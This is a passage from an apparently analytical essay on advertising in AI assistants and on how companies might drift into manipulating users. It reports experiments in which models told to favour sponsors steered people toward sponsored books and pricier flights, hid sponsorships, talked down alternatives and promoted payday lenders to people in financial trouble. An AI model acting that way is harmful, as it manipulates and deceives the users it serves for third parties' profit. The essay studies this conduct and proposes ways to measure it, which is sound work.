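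Ad revenue is harder to determine. Within six weeks of launch, OpenAI's ads were reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Meta takes in $100 million in less than five hours. OpenAI's figure dates from the early test, so the company probably earns much more from ads now, but the gap suggests how much that revenue could still grow.

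### What rivals have chosen

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how Microsoft and Google place advertisements. Microsoft's Copilot puts them below the answer and adds a line explaining how each one relates to the conversation. Google can show them above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with advertisements in 2024, and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also carries them, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

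*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google could afford to wait because its search advertising already makes a lot of money.

Landes's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT for Free Users in the U.S* reports that Anthropic markets Claude as free of advertising. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that people tell an assistant private things and shouldn't have to wonder whether its advice serves an advertiser. It added that even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers would give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend with it. Because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, this commitment costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing the policy and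 said it would explain its reasons if it did. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic's ad-free status will be temporary.

### The book-choice experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what can happen when a company lets sponsors influence its AI assistant's conversations with users. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles, which the participants expected to receive. The researchers picked a fifth of the results at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average.

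One group used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. People in the other four groups each talked to one of five leading AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of these four groups, the chat also displayed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

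| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and each participant's score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The detection score is the average across the group.

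People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing search with chat did not reliably change the share of people who chose one, but that share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The models praised sponsored books and tailored their pitch to the reader, but their success correlated most strongly with describing the other books flatly or with many caveats. Because the models chose their own tactics, the experiment doesn't prove which ones worked. The models rarely invented facts, which makes the influence hard to spot. Someone who checks every statement about the recommended book may find nothing false, and a lukewarm description of another book looks like honest criticism.

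When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, the models used these tactics less and persuaded fewer people, but only about 15% of participants noticed any bias. A company that wanted to steer its customers would have to decide how many sales to give up to keep the steering hidden.

The labels and the warning had surprisingly little effect. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, even though participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and saw which ones. Perhaps they noticed the labels without realising that the chatbot was also talking down the other books.

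The experiment could overstate the effect in real shops, because people weren't spending their own money and may not have cared much which book they got. It could also understate the effect, since a real advertiser would aim each book at the readers most likely to want it.

### Whether people stood by their books

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose model had tried to persuade them and by about 3 points in the neutral chat group. In the search group, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

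Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced real conviction, because most people who had kept their book still kept it after they learned about the persuasion. This is one of the few experiments that come close to an endorsement test, and at first sight the models do fairly well on it.

However, a 5-point drop is large when only about 35% had kept the book to begin with, because it means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. If everyone who changed their mind had chosen a sponsored book, and people had kept sponsored and ordinary books equally often, then nearly a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book gave it up.

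The choice between a book and a dollar is also a weak test. Someone might think a sponsored novel is worth more than a dollar and still wish the chatbot had mentioned a better one. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they would have preferred another book or whether they accepted the method. About two thirds of participants took the dollar from the start, so most of them didn't feel strongly about their choice, however they had made it.

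Under the first condition of the two-part test proposed earlier, the persuasion isn't manipulation if the labels and the warning count as a plain explanation, because it worked almost as well with them. But participants who had seen the labels gave up their books after the debriefing about as often as those who hadn't, so they apparently learned something new from it. A plain explanation would have to say that the chatbot was playing down the other books, and the experiment didn't test an explanation that did.

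An earlier experiment offers some evidence on the second condition, whether people reject the method. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that either had no advertisements or included them in its answers, with or without labels. People struggled to spot the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive. A company that relied on ratings would therefore have missed their objections.

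The book experiment covered one choice in one session, and nobody checked whether it changed what people wanted to read next. It is also weak evidence about ChatGPT's current advertisements, because OpenAI says it keeps them separate from the answers. The neutral chat is a closer comparison, and the sponsored books gained little in it.

### Conflicts between users and sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a gentler instruction than the clear orders used in the book experiment. They set up 23 models as travel assistants and asked them to favour flights from sponsoring airlines, but left them free to decline. When a user wanted a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time.

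In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Most models still brought up the sponsored alternative, often without disclosing the sponsorship. In a third test, someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive, if this was necessary for the user's benefit.

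| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising an alternative | Promoted payday lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

No model did well on everything. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted the lenders and recommended the expensive flight less often than the other three, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. They also gave some models a maths problem and encouraged them to promote study services where necessary. All of these models tried to solve the problem themselves, though many also advertised a study service.

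Instructions to put the customer first helped with many models but backfired with GPT-5.1, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. So a travel site can't assume that one sentence in its instructions will protect its customers.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download, and found broadly similar behaviour. They also showed that the exact rates depend on how researchers grade the replies. Three AI graders assessed the same replies and estimated the share of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. Estimates for hidden sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%, so the middle column of the table is the least reliable.

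In one test, they told GPT-3.5 Turbo how rich the user was and how much commission the site would earn. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. The model seems to have followed the instruction to favour sponsors except when this would plainly hurt the user, and the company's profit seems to have had little effect. A model trained to earn commission might behave differently. It could learn which customers don't compare prices, just as Williams and colleagues' model learned which users would reward bad advice.

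All these models date from 2025 or earlier, except some that Maier and colleagues added, and newer models may handle such conflicts better. The tests also assume that a company chooses to give its model sponsors. They show that it could do so with a sentence or two of instructions and that the model's safety training wouldn't reliably prevent it.

### What users can do

Users can sometimes defend themselves with a short request. Maier and colleagues added one to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero across the two OpenAI models they tested.

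| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten downloadable models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without a table, so most of the improvement probably came from telling the model how to decide. A rule like that works for flights, which people can compare on price and times. A reader who wants a good novel can't give the model such a simple rule, and the models in the book experiment could steer people by making some novels sound dull.

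People also have to suspect a problem before they use the defence, and few participants in the book experiment noticed any bias. People in trouble are even less likely to think of using it. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials of that test, and the ten downloadable models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues conclude that only better safety training can protect people in that position. They expect price-comparison sites to limit the damage elsewhere, as such sites did when airline fares became confusing.

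### What audits of real products have found

These experiments show what companies could do, but audits of deployed products have so far found something much milder. In August 2026, Emma Lurie and colleagues published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit of ChatGPT's advertising that used 91 simulated accounts. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, accounts that represented people on lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the audit found ChatGPT's advertisements below the answer and separate from its text. SE Ranking likewise found every advertisement in its sample below the answer.

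The placement of advertisements can't show whether the answers favour advertisers. One possible test would be to count how often ChatGPT cites an advertiser's website in the answer above its advertisement. But we would expect some overlap even if the answers were unbiased, since a large hotel site is likely both to be a source for an answer about hotels and to advertise. The count would also miss answers that favour a company without citing it.

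Some audit findings suggest that the advertising is clumsy. Search Engine Land reports that about 14% of the advertisements in SE Ranking's study didn't match the topic of the conversation. When users mentioned a brand such as Netflix, ChatGPT sometimes showed an advertisement for one of that brand's competitors, which is an old practice in search advertising.

So the audits provide no good evidence that OpenAI steers ChatGPT's answers towards advertisers. But they mostly examined the advertisements, and a slight bias in the answers would be hard for outsiders to detect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users can't check for such a bias without access to how OpenAI trains its models.

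Paid content can also reach an assistant whose maker sells no advertising. Assistants increasingly use outside tools to search and shop, and many connect to them through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef and colleagues examined about 101,000 publicly accessible services that use this standard and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Most of the advertisements these services returned were links that earn the operator a commission. Only 9.3% of the advertisements were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 42% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for.

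Such advertising is still rare, and the researchers didn't check what the assistants then told their users. But an assistant that receives an unlabelled paid result may pass it on as its own advice. OpenAI could keep its promise not to sell answers and still give some that somebody had paid to influence.

### Whether the separation will last

Companies have good reasons to keep advertisements out of their assistants' answers. If OpenAI secretly sold recommendations after promising not to, US regulators could treat this as deception, and EU law requires online platforms to label advertisements. A single employee could expose the scheme. Customers also seem to accept obvious advertisements fairly well. In a Forrester survey of 409 people who use AI tools to find answers, 83% said they would keep using free versions that carried advertisements. Respondents in general disliked anything that blurred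 information with promotion, however, so a company that did this would risk losing customers.

Honest labels may help keep advertisements out of the body of an answer. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers that differed only in where the same advertisement appeared. Labelling it as sponsored shifted their preferences towards having it at the end, which is roughly where OpenAI puts it. But people also tended to like an answer less when its advertisement was easier to notice, so what users prefer conflicts with what advertisers pay for.

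The strongest reason to expect erosion is that a company could earn much more. In the book experiment, about 268 of every 1,000 people chose a sponsored book after chatting with a neutral model, and 612 did after chatting with a persuasive one. A shop that earned a dollar for each sponsored choice would give up $344 per 1,000 customers by keeping its model neutral. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that advertising gives the developer a second customer, the advertiser, who has far more money to spend than the user.

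By August 2026, OpenAI allowed some health and finance advertisements and had changed its advertising rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). It also reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models" (Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). It plans to test more conversational advertisements but hasn't said when (*ChatGPT Shows Ads*). None of this breaks the promise about answers, and a new business would be expected to adjust its rules. But Google's advertising labels became harder to notice for years, even though Google didn't openly sell its ordinary search results, which suggests that a boundary can hold formally while becoming harder for users to see.

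Separation also doesn't stop a company from targeting people with advertisements when they are vulnerable. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to interpret what a person wants over several turns of a conversation. Calo's doughnut shop had to guess when a customer's resistance was low, but people often tell an assistant outright. Rules about sensitive topics help in obvious cases, such as illness, but help less when someone mentions being bored and lonely after midnight.

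The answers could also drift towards shopping even if no advertiser influences them and nobody tells the model to sell. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT that users like equally. Asked about back pain, one suggests exercises, and the other suggests exercises and a better chair. The second version leads to more conversations about furniture, and so to more advertising income. If staff consider that income when deciding which version to release, they will tend to pick versions that turn conversations towards shopping. This is the same mechanism as in the third view, but with income in place of viewing time.

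To stop advertising from turning its assistant's advice into manipulation, OpenAI would have to keep advertising income out of the measures it uses to choose between models, as well as keep advertisers away from the answers. Outsiders would need to see its release decisions to know whether it had kept that income out.

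## Which studies would show whether the tendency is real

OpenAI's release decisions would show how one company weighs advertising income against its users' interests, but testing whether technology companies drift into manipulation requires evidence from many of them. Researchers should also decide in advance what each explanation predicts, because almost any result can seem to fit an explanation afterwards.

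### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition drives manipulation | It increases after rivals enter | It falls or stays level after they enter |
| Dominance drives manipulation | It increases after a merger, or once users can't easily leave | Neither event makes a difference |
| Optimisation drives manipulation | It follows the measure a company pursues, whatever its market | Changing the measure makes no difference |
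| Markets correct manipulation | It fades as users learn | Experienced users fall for it as often as new ones |

Real events rarely test one explanation at a time. When a large company buys a small one, the small company's users may find it harder to leave, but its staff may also start working towards the buyer's targets. Either dominance or optimisation could therefore explain an increase in manipulation after the merger. Researchers could separate the two by studying companies that changed the measure they optimised while their market stayed much the same, as Facebook did in 2018 when it began to favour posts that drew comments.

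Users' learning is hard to detect in averages, because companies may invent new tricks as fast as users see through old ones. To detect it, researchers would have to follow individual tricks and individual users.

ZEW's *Apps in Less Competitive Markets Collect More User Data* offers a little evidence on dominance from a study of Google's app store. The researchers identified each app's competitors from the similar apps the store suggests, then counted how many of 25 privacy-sensitive permissions the app requested, such as access to location or contacts. Apps with less competition collected more data. But collecting data isn't manipulation, and an app may have become dominant partly because its data helped improve it.

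Day and Stemler argue in a 2019 article, as summarised by the website Deceptive Patterns, that competition would help users by spreading information about dark patterns. But in Gabaix and Laibson's printer model, a company gains nothing by exposing a rival's trick, which suggests that competition wouldn't spread this information. Researchers could check whether companies start warning customers about each other's tricks when a market becomes more competitive.

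### Scoring old designs

Researchers could test the competition and dominance predictions by collecting old versions of companies' sign-up, settings and cancellation pages and scoring how manipulative they are. The scorers shouldn't know which pages came after a merger or a rival's arrival. Researchers also need similar companies whose market position didn't change for comparison, because design trends affect them all. Suppose 20% of companies in both groups make cancelling hard at first, and three years later 35% of those that merged and 30% of the rest do. The mergers would then explain about 5 points of the merged companies' 15-point rise.

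The nearest existing study, *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2025), captured consent screens on 2,400 websites every month for nine months and compared sites before and after regulators announced enforcement action. Afterwards, the share of sites with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points. A researcher could use the same method to compare sites before and after mergers.

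The main flaw is measurement error. Guo's software found only 76% of the screens that hid the option to reject. If it missed a quarter of them every month, a real increase from 20% of sites to 30% would look like an increase from 15% to 22.5%. It would be worse if companies switched to tricks the software had never seen, because their scores would then improve.

Researchers can find older pages in public archives. *Internet Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Trackers* (Lerner, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to measure how websites had tracked their visitors since 1996. Court documents can supply some pages that public archives lack. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (Gray, Mildner and Gairola, 2023) used the FTC's complaint to analyse Amazon's cancellation process as a sequence. A single screenshot would miss obstacles that build up from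 page to page.

Researchers could also revisit the shopping sites that Mathur and colleagues searched for *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019). That study identified 22 outside suppliers whose software enabled dark patterns on other companies' sites. If many shops use the same supplier, their designs may get worse together when the supplier updates its product, regardless of any change in each shop's market position.

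### Opening the companies' test archives

To see how a company made its choices, researchers would go through its archive of A/B tests and count how often it released a version that raised use but lowered users' satisfaction some weeks later. They would need the results of every test, including tests of versions the company rejected, and a record of what managers knew when they decided.

Some of these cases would be due to chance. If a company released 1,000 versions that had no effect on satisfaction, about 25 would still appear to lower it at the usual 5% threshold, and another 25 would appear to raise it. We would therefore learn more by comparing released versions with rejected ones than by counting cases. Suppose a young company released 60% of the versions that raised use and left satisfaction unchanged, but only 20% of those that raised use and lowered satisfaction. If ten years later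 it still released 60% of the first group but now released 55% of the second, lower satisfaction would have almost stopped affecting its decisions about what to release.

The main flaw is that companies may not have measured satisfaction late enough, or at all. Satisfaction also differs from endorsement. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that people who chose through a chatbot were happier with the experience than people who used a search engine, but were no more confident that the book suited them.

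No published study seems to cover a whole archive. The nearest example is the GPT-4o update, a single release for which some test results and some staff objections are public. Researchers in Europe have asked for companies' A/B test data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

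### Keeping some people off personalisation

A company could test whether personalised feeds change what people want by randomly assigning new users to a personalised or an unpersonalised feed for a year or more. Giving both groups the same feed afterwards would show whether any difference lasted. The study should start with new users because the second X experiment suggests that switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

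Carroll and colleagues suggested using a feed of random items to approximate having no recommender. But a random feed would be dull, and many people would leave. If 40% of the random-feed group left and only 10% of the comparison group did, the people who remained would no longer be comparable. Researchers would have to keep in touch with those who left, which makes the study more expensive. A newest-first feed would keep more people, but it would still show posts from friends who chose what to share after seeing personalised feeds.

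The existing experiments are much shorter. The one by Akbulut and colleagues lasted five days, and the second X experiment lasted seven weeks.

In the EU, users of very large platforms can already choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. People who choose it probably differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Instead, a platform could remind a random half of its users that the option exists. If the reminder led an extra 10% of them to switch, and the reminded half scored an average of 1 point lower on interest in outrage, the effect on those who switched because of the reminder would be about 10 points. The drawback is that detecting an effect diluted to a tenth of its size takes about a hundred times as many people.

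Data protection rules would complicate such a study. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advises platforms not to steer users towards the feed based on profiling and not to keep collecting data to profile those who turn it off. The company would hold less information about those users, so researchers would probably have to survey them with their consent.

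### Asking people once they know

In an endorsement study, researchers would randomly assign people to different versions of a product, explain fully how each version worked, and ask whether they stood by their choices and accepted the method. It would help to ask again after a few weeks without the product, since using it can itself lead people to approve. The book experiment comes closest to this design, but it covered only one choice on one day.

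The answers also depend on how researchers ask. In a pilot for the book experiment, nearly everyone gave up the book for $2, which would have left very few people with a book to reject after the explanation. Salvi and colleagues therefore offered $1 instead.

The wording of the explanation can sway people in either direction. "The software learned what you enjoy" and "the software learned when you were too tired to stop" could both be true of the same feed. Researchers could randomly vary the wording and report how much the result changes, or ask the company and its critics to agree on a text before the study begins.

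### Training one assistant for different goals

The optimisation view predicts that changing the goal changes the manipulation even when everything else stays the same. AI models allow an unusually direct test. Researchers could train three copies of a model, one on users' immediate ratings, one on whether users return the next day, and one on whether users stand by its advice a month later. The same people would then use each copy for several weeks, in random order and without knowing which was which.

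*PRISM-X* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar structure. Each participant talked to four versions of a model side by side, under labels such as "Model A". One version was unmodified, one was trained on many people's pooled preferences, one was trained on the participant's own preferences, and one was given personalised instructions. Participants could spend as long as they liked with each version, so the researchers could compare how highly people rated a version with how long they used it. But the versions differed mainly in whose preferences they reflected, and participants did not use them over several weeks.

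Kirk and colleagues ran a longer experiment, but each person used only one version, and the researchers set its warmth directly instead of training it for a particular goal.

The main flaw in having the same people try each copy is that one copy may change them before they try the next. People who have been flattered for a month may find an honest assistant cold, as some people who were used to GPT-4o found GPT-5. If so, only the first month provides a clean comparison, and that comparison is between different people. Outsiders could run a small version of this study with models that anyone can download, but a company could much more easily train a model on whether thousands of real people come back.

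### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 90% of people using one version of a product stand by their choices after a full explanation, and researchers want to know whether a new version lowers this to 88%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there isn't one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

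- *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.88, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects quickly become expensive to study:

| Endorsement falls from 90% to | People needed per group |
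|---|---|
| 85% | About 680 |
| 88% | About 3,800 |
| 89% | About 14,700 |

Even a fall of two percentage points would matter, because among 100 million users it would mean two million more people rejecting what a product had led them to do.

For a company with as many weekly users as ChatGPT, the 7,700 people across the two groups would be about one user in 100,000. Outside researchers have to recruit and pay participants. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour for five sessions that averaged 26 minutes, plus a $4 bonus for finishing. At those rates, 7,700 people would cost about $360,000, and a month of weekday sessions would cost about $1.3 million, not counting staff or replacements for people who drop out.

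Testing for drift requires even more people, because researchers have to compare the effect at two times. They would need about 8,000 people in each of four groups to detect that a company's new features lowered endorsement by 2 points in one year and by 4 points five years later.

### Who can get the data

Companies hold nearly all the records these studies need, and researchers' access to them has shrunk. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether measures such as Meta's new limits for teenagers work. A British taskforce whose report she led found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving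 access to social media data*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications because so many of these companies have their European base there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the company directly for data that is already publicly accessible. Under Article 40(4), they can request internal data, but a national regulator must vet them first. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure, show that they need it, and publish their results free of charge. Their research must also concern "systemic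 risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health.

Few of the designs above could use only public data. The second route has been open since October 2025, and so far it has produced very little. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe applying on the first day for data about paid political content on TikTok. Nearly four months later, they learned that their application had failed on five of seven criteria. The authority deciding the application found that they hadn't proved they were eligible researchers, although their team worked at two Dutch universities, because their documents weren't in one of its official languages. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

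Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said nobody had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Weller told the conference in mid-September that regulators still hadn't approved any applications. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this kind of access to study Google's AI Overviews, but AlgorithmWatch itself announced only that it was requesting the data.

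The Commission has enforced the rules on public data more firmly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for improving access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

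These rules are only starting to cover AI assistants. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect its duties to begin in January 2027. They note that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, so it is unclear how much researchers could ask about ordinary conversations, where flattery and emotional reliance are most likely.

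Even if regulators begin to approve requests, researchers have to ask for specific data without knowing exactly what a company holds. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these superficial. Article 40(4) should in principle cover old A/B tests that bear on a systemic risk. It doesn't require a company to turn off personalisation for some users for a year or to train three copies of a model, so those studies would need the company's cooperation or a new law.

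### Results that would refute the claim or leave it open

Suppose researchers followed several hundred companies from their early years and measured what share of each company's influence on users' wants was manipulative under the two-part test. If that share fell by 1 point as the companies gained influence, with a margin of error of 3 points, the true change could be a rise of at most 2 points, which would rule out any drift large enough to worry about. The sample would have to include companies that failed. If manipulative companies grow faster, large companies will be more manipulative on average even if no company changes.

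Long studies comparing personalised and unpersonalised feeds could refute part of the claim. If people in both groups wanted much the same things after two years, and the study was large enough to detect small differences, personalisation wouldn't have the lasting influence that critics fear. Companies might still change what people want through advertising or conversation.

A small study that found no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, enough to detect the moderate effects they were looking for, but a study of that size would detect a fall in endorsement from 90% to 88% only about one time in seven.

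Fewer visible dark patterns wouldn't refute the claim, because companies might have moved from hidden settings to recommendations that outsiders can't see. More subscription traps wouldn't confirm it, since they don't change what people want. If users of large companies' products approved of the companies' methods only while using the products, we couldn't tell whether the companies were treating them well or had become better at winning their approval.

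Manipulation might also increase by the same amount at companies that gained influence and at companies that didn't. Users would then be worse off, but probably because of something all the companies share, such as cheaper software for running tests, rather than because some of them gained influence.
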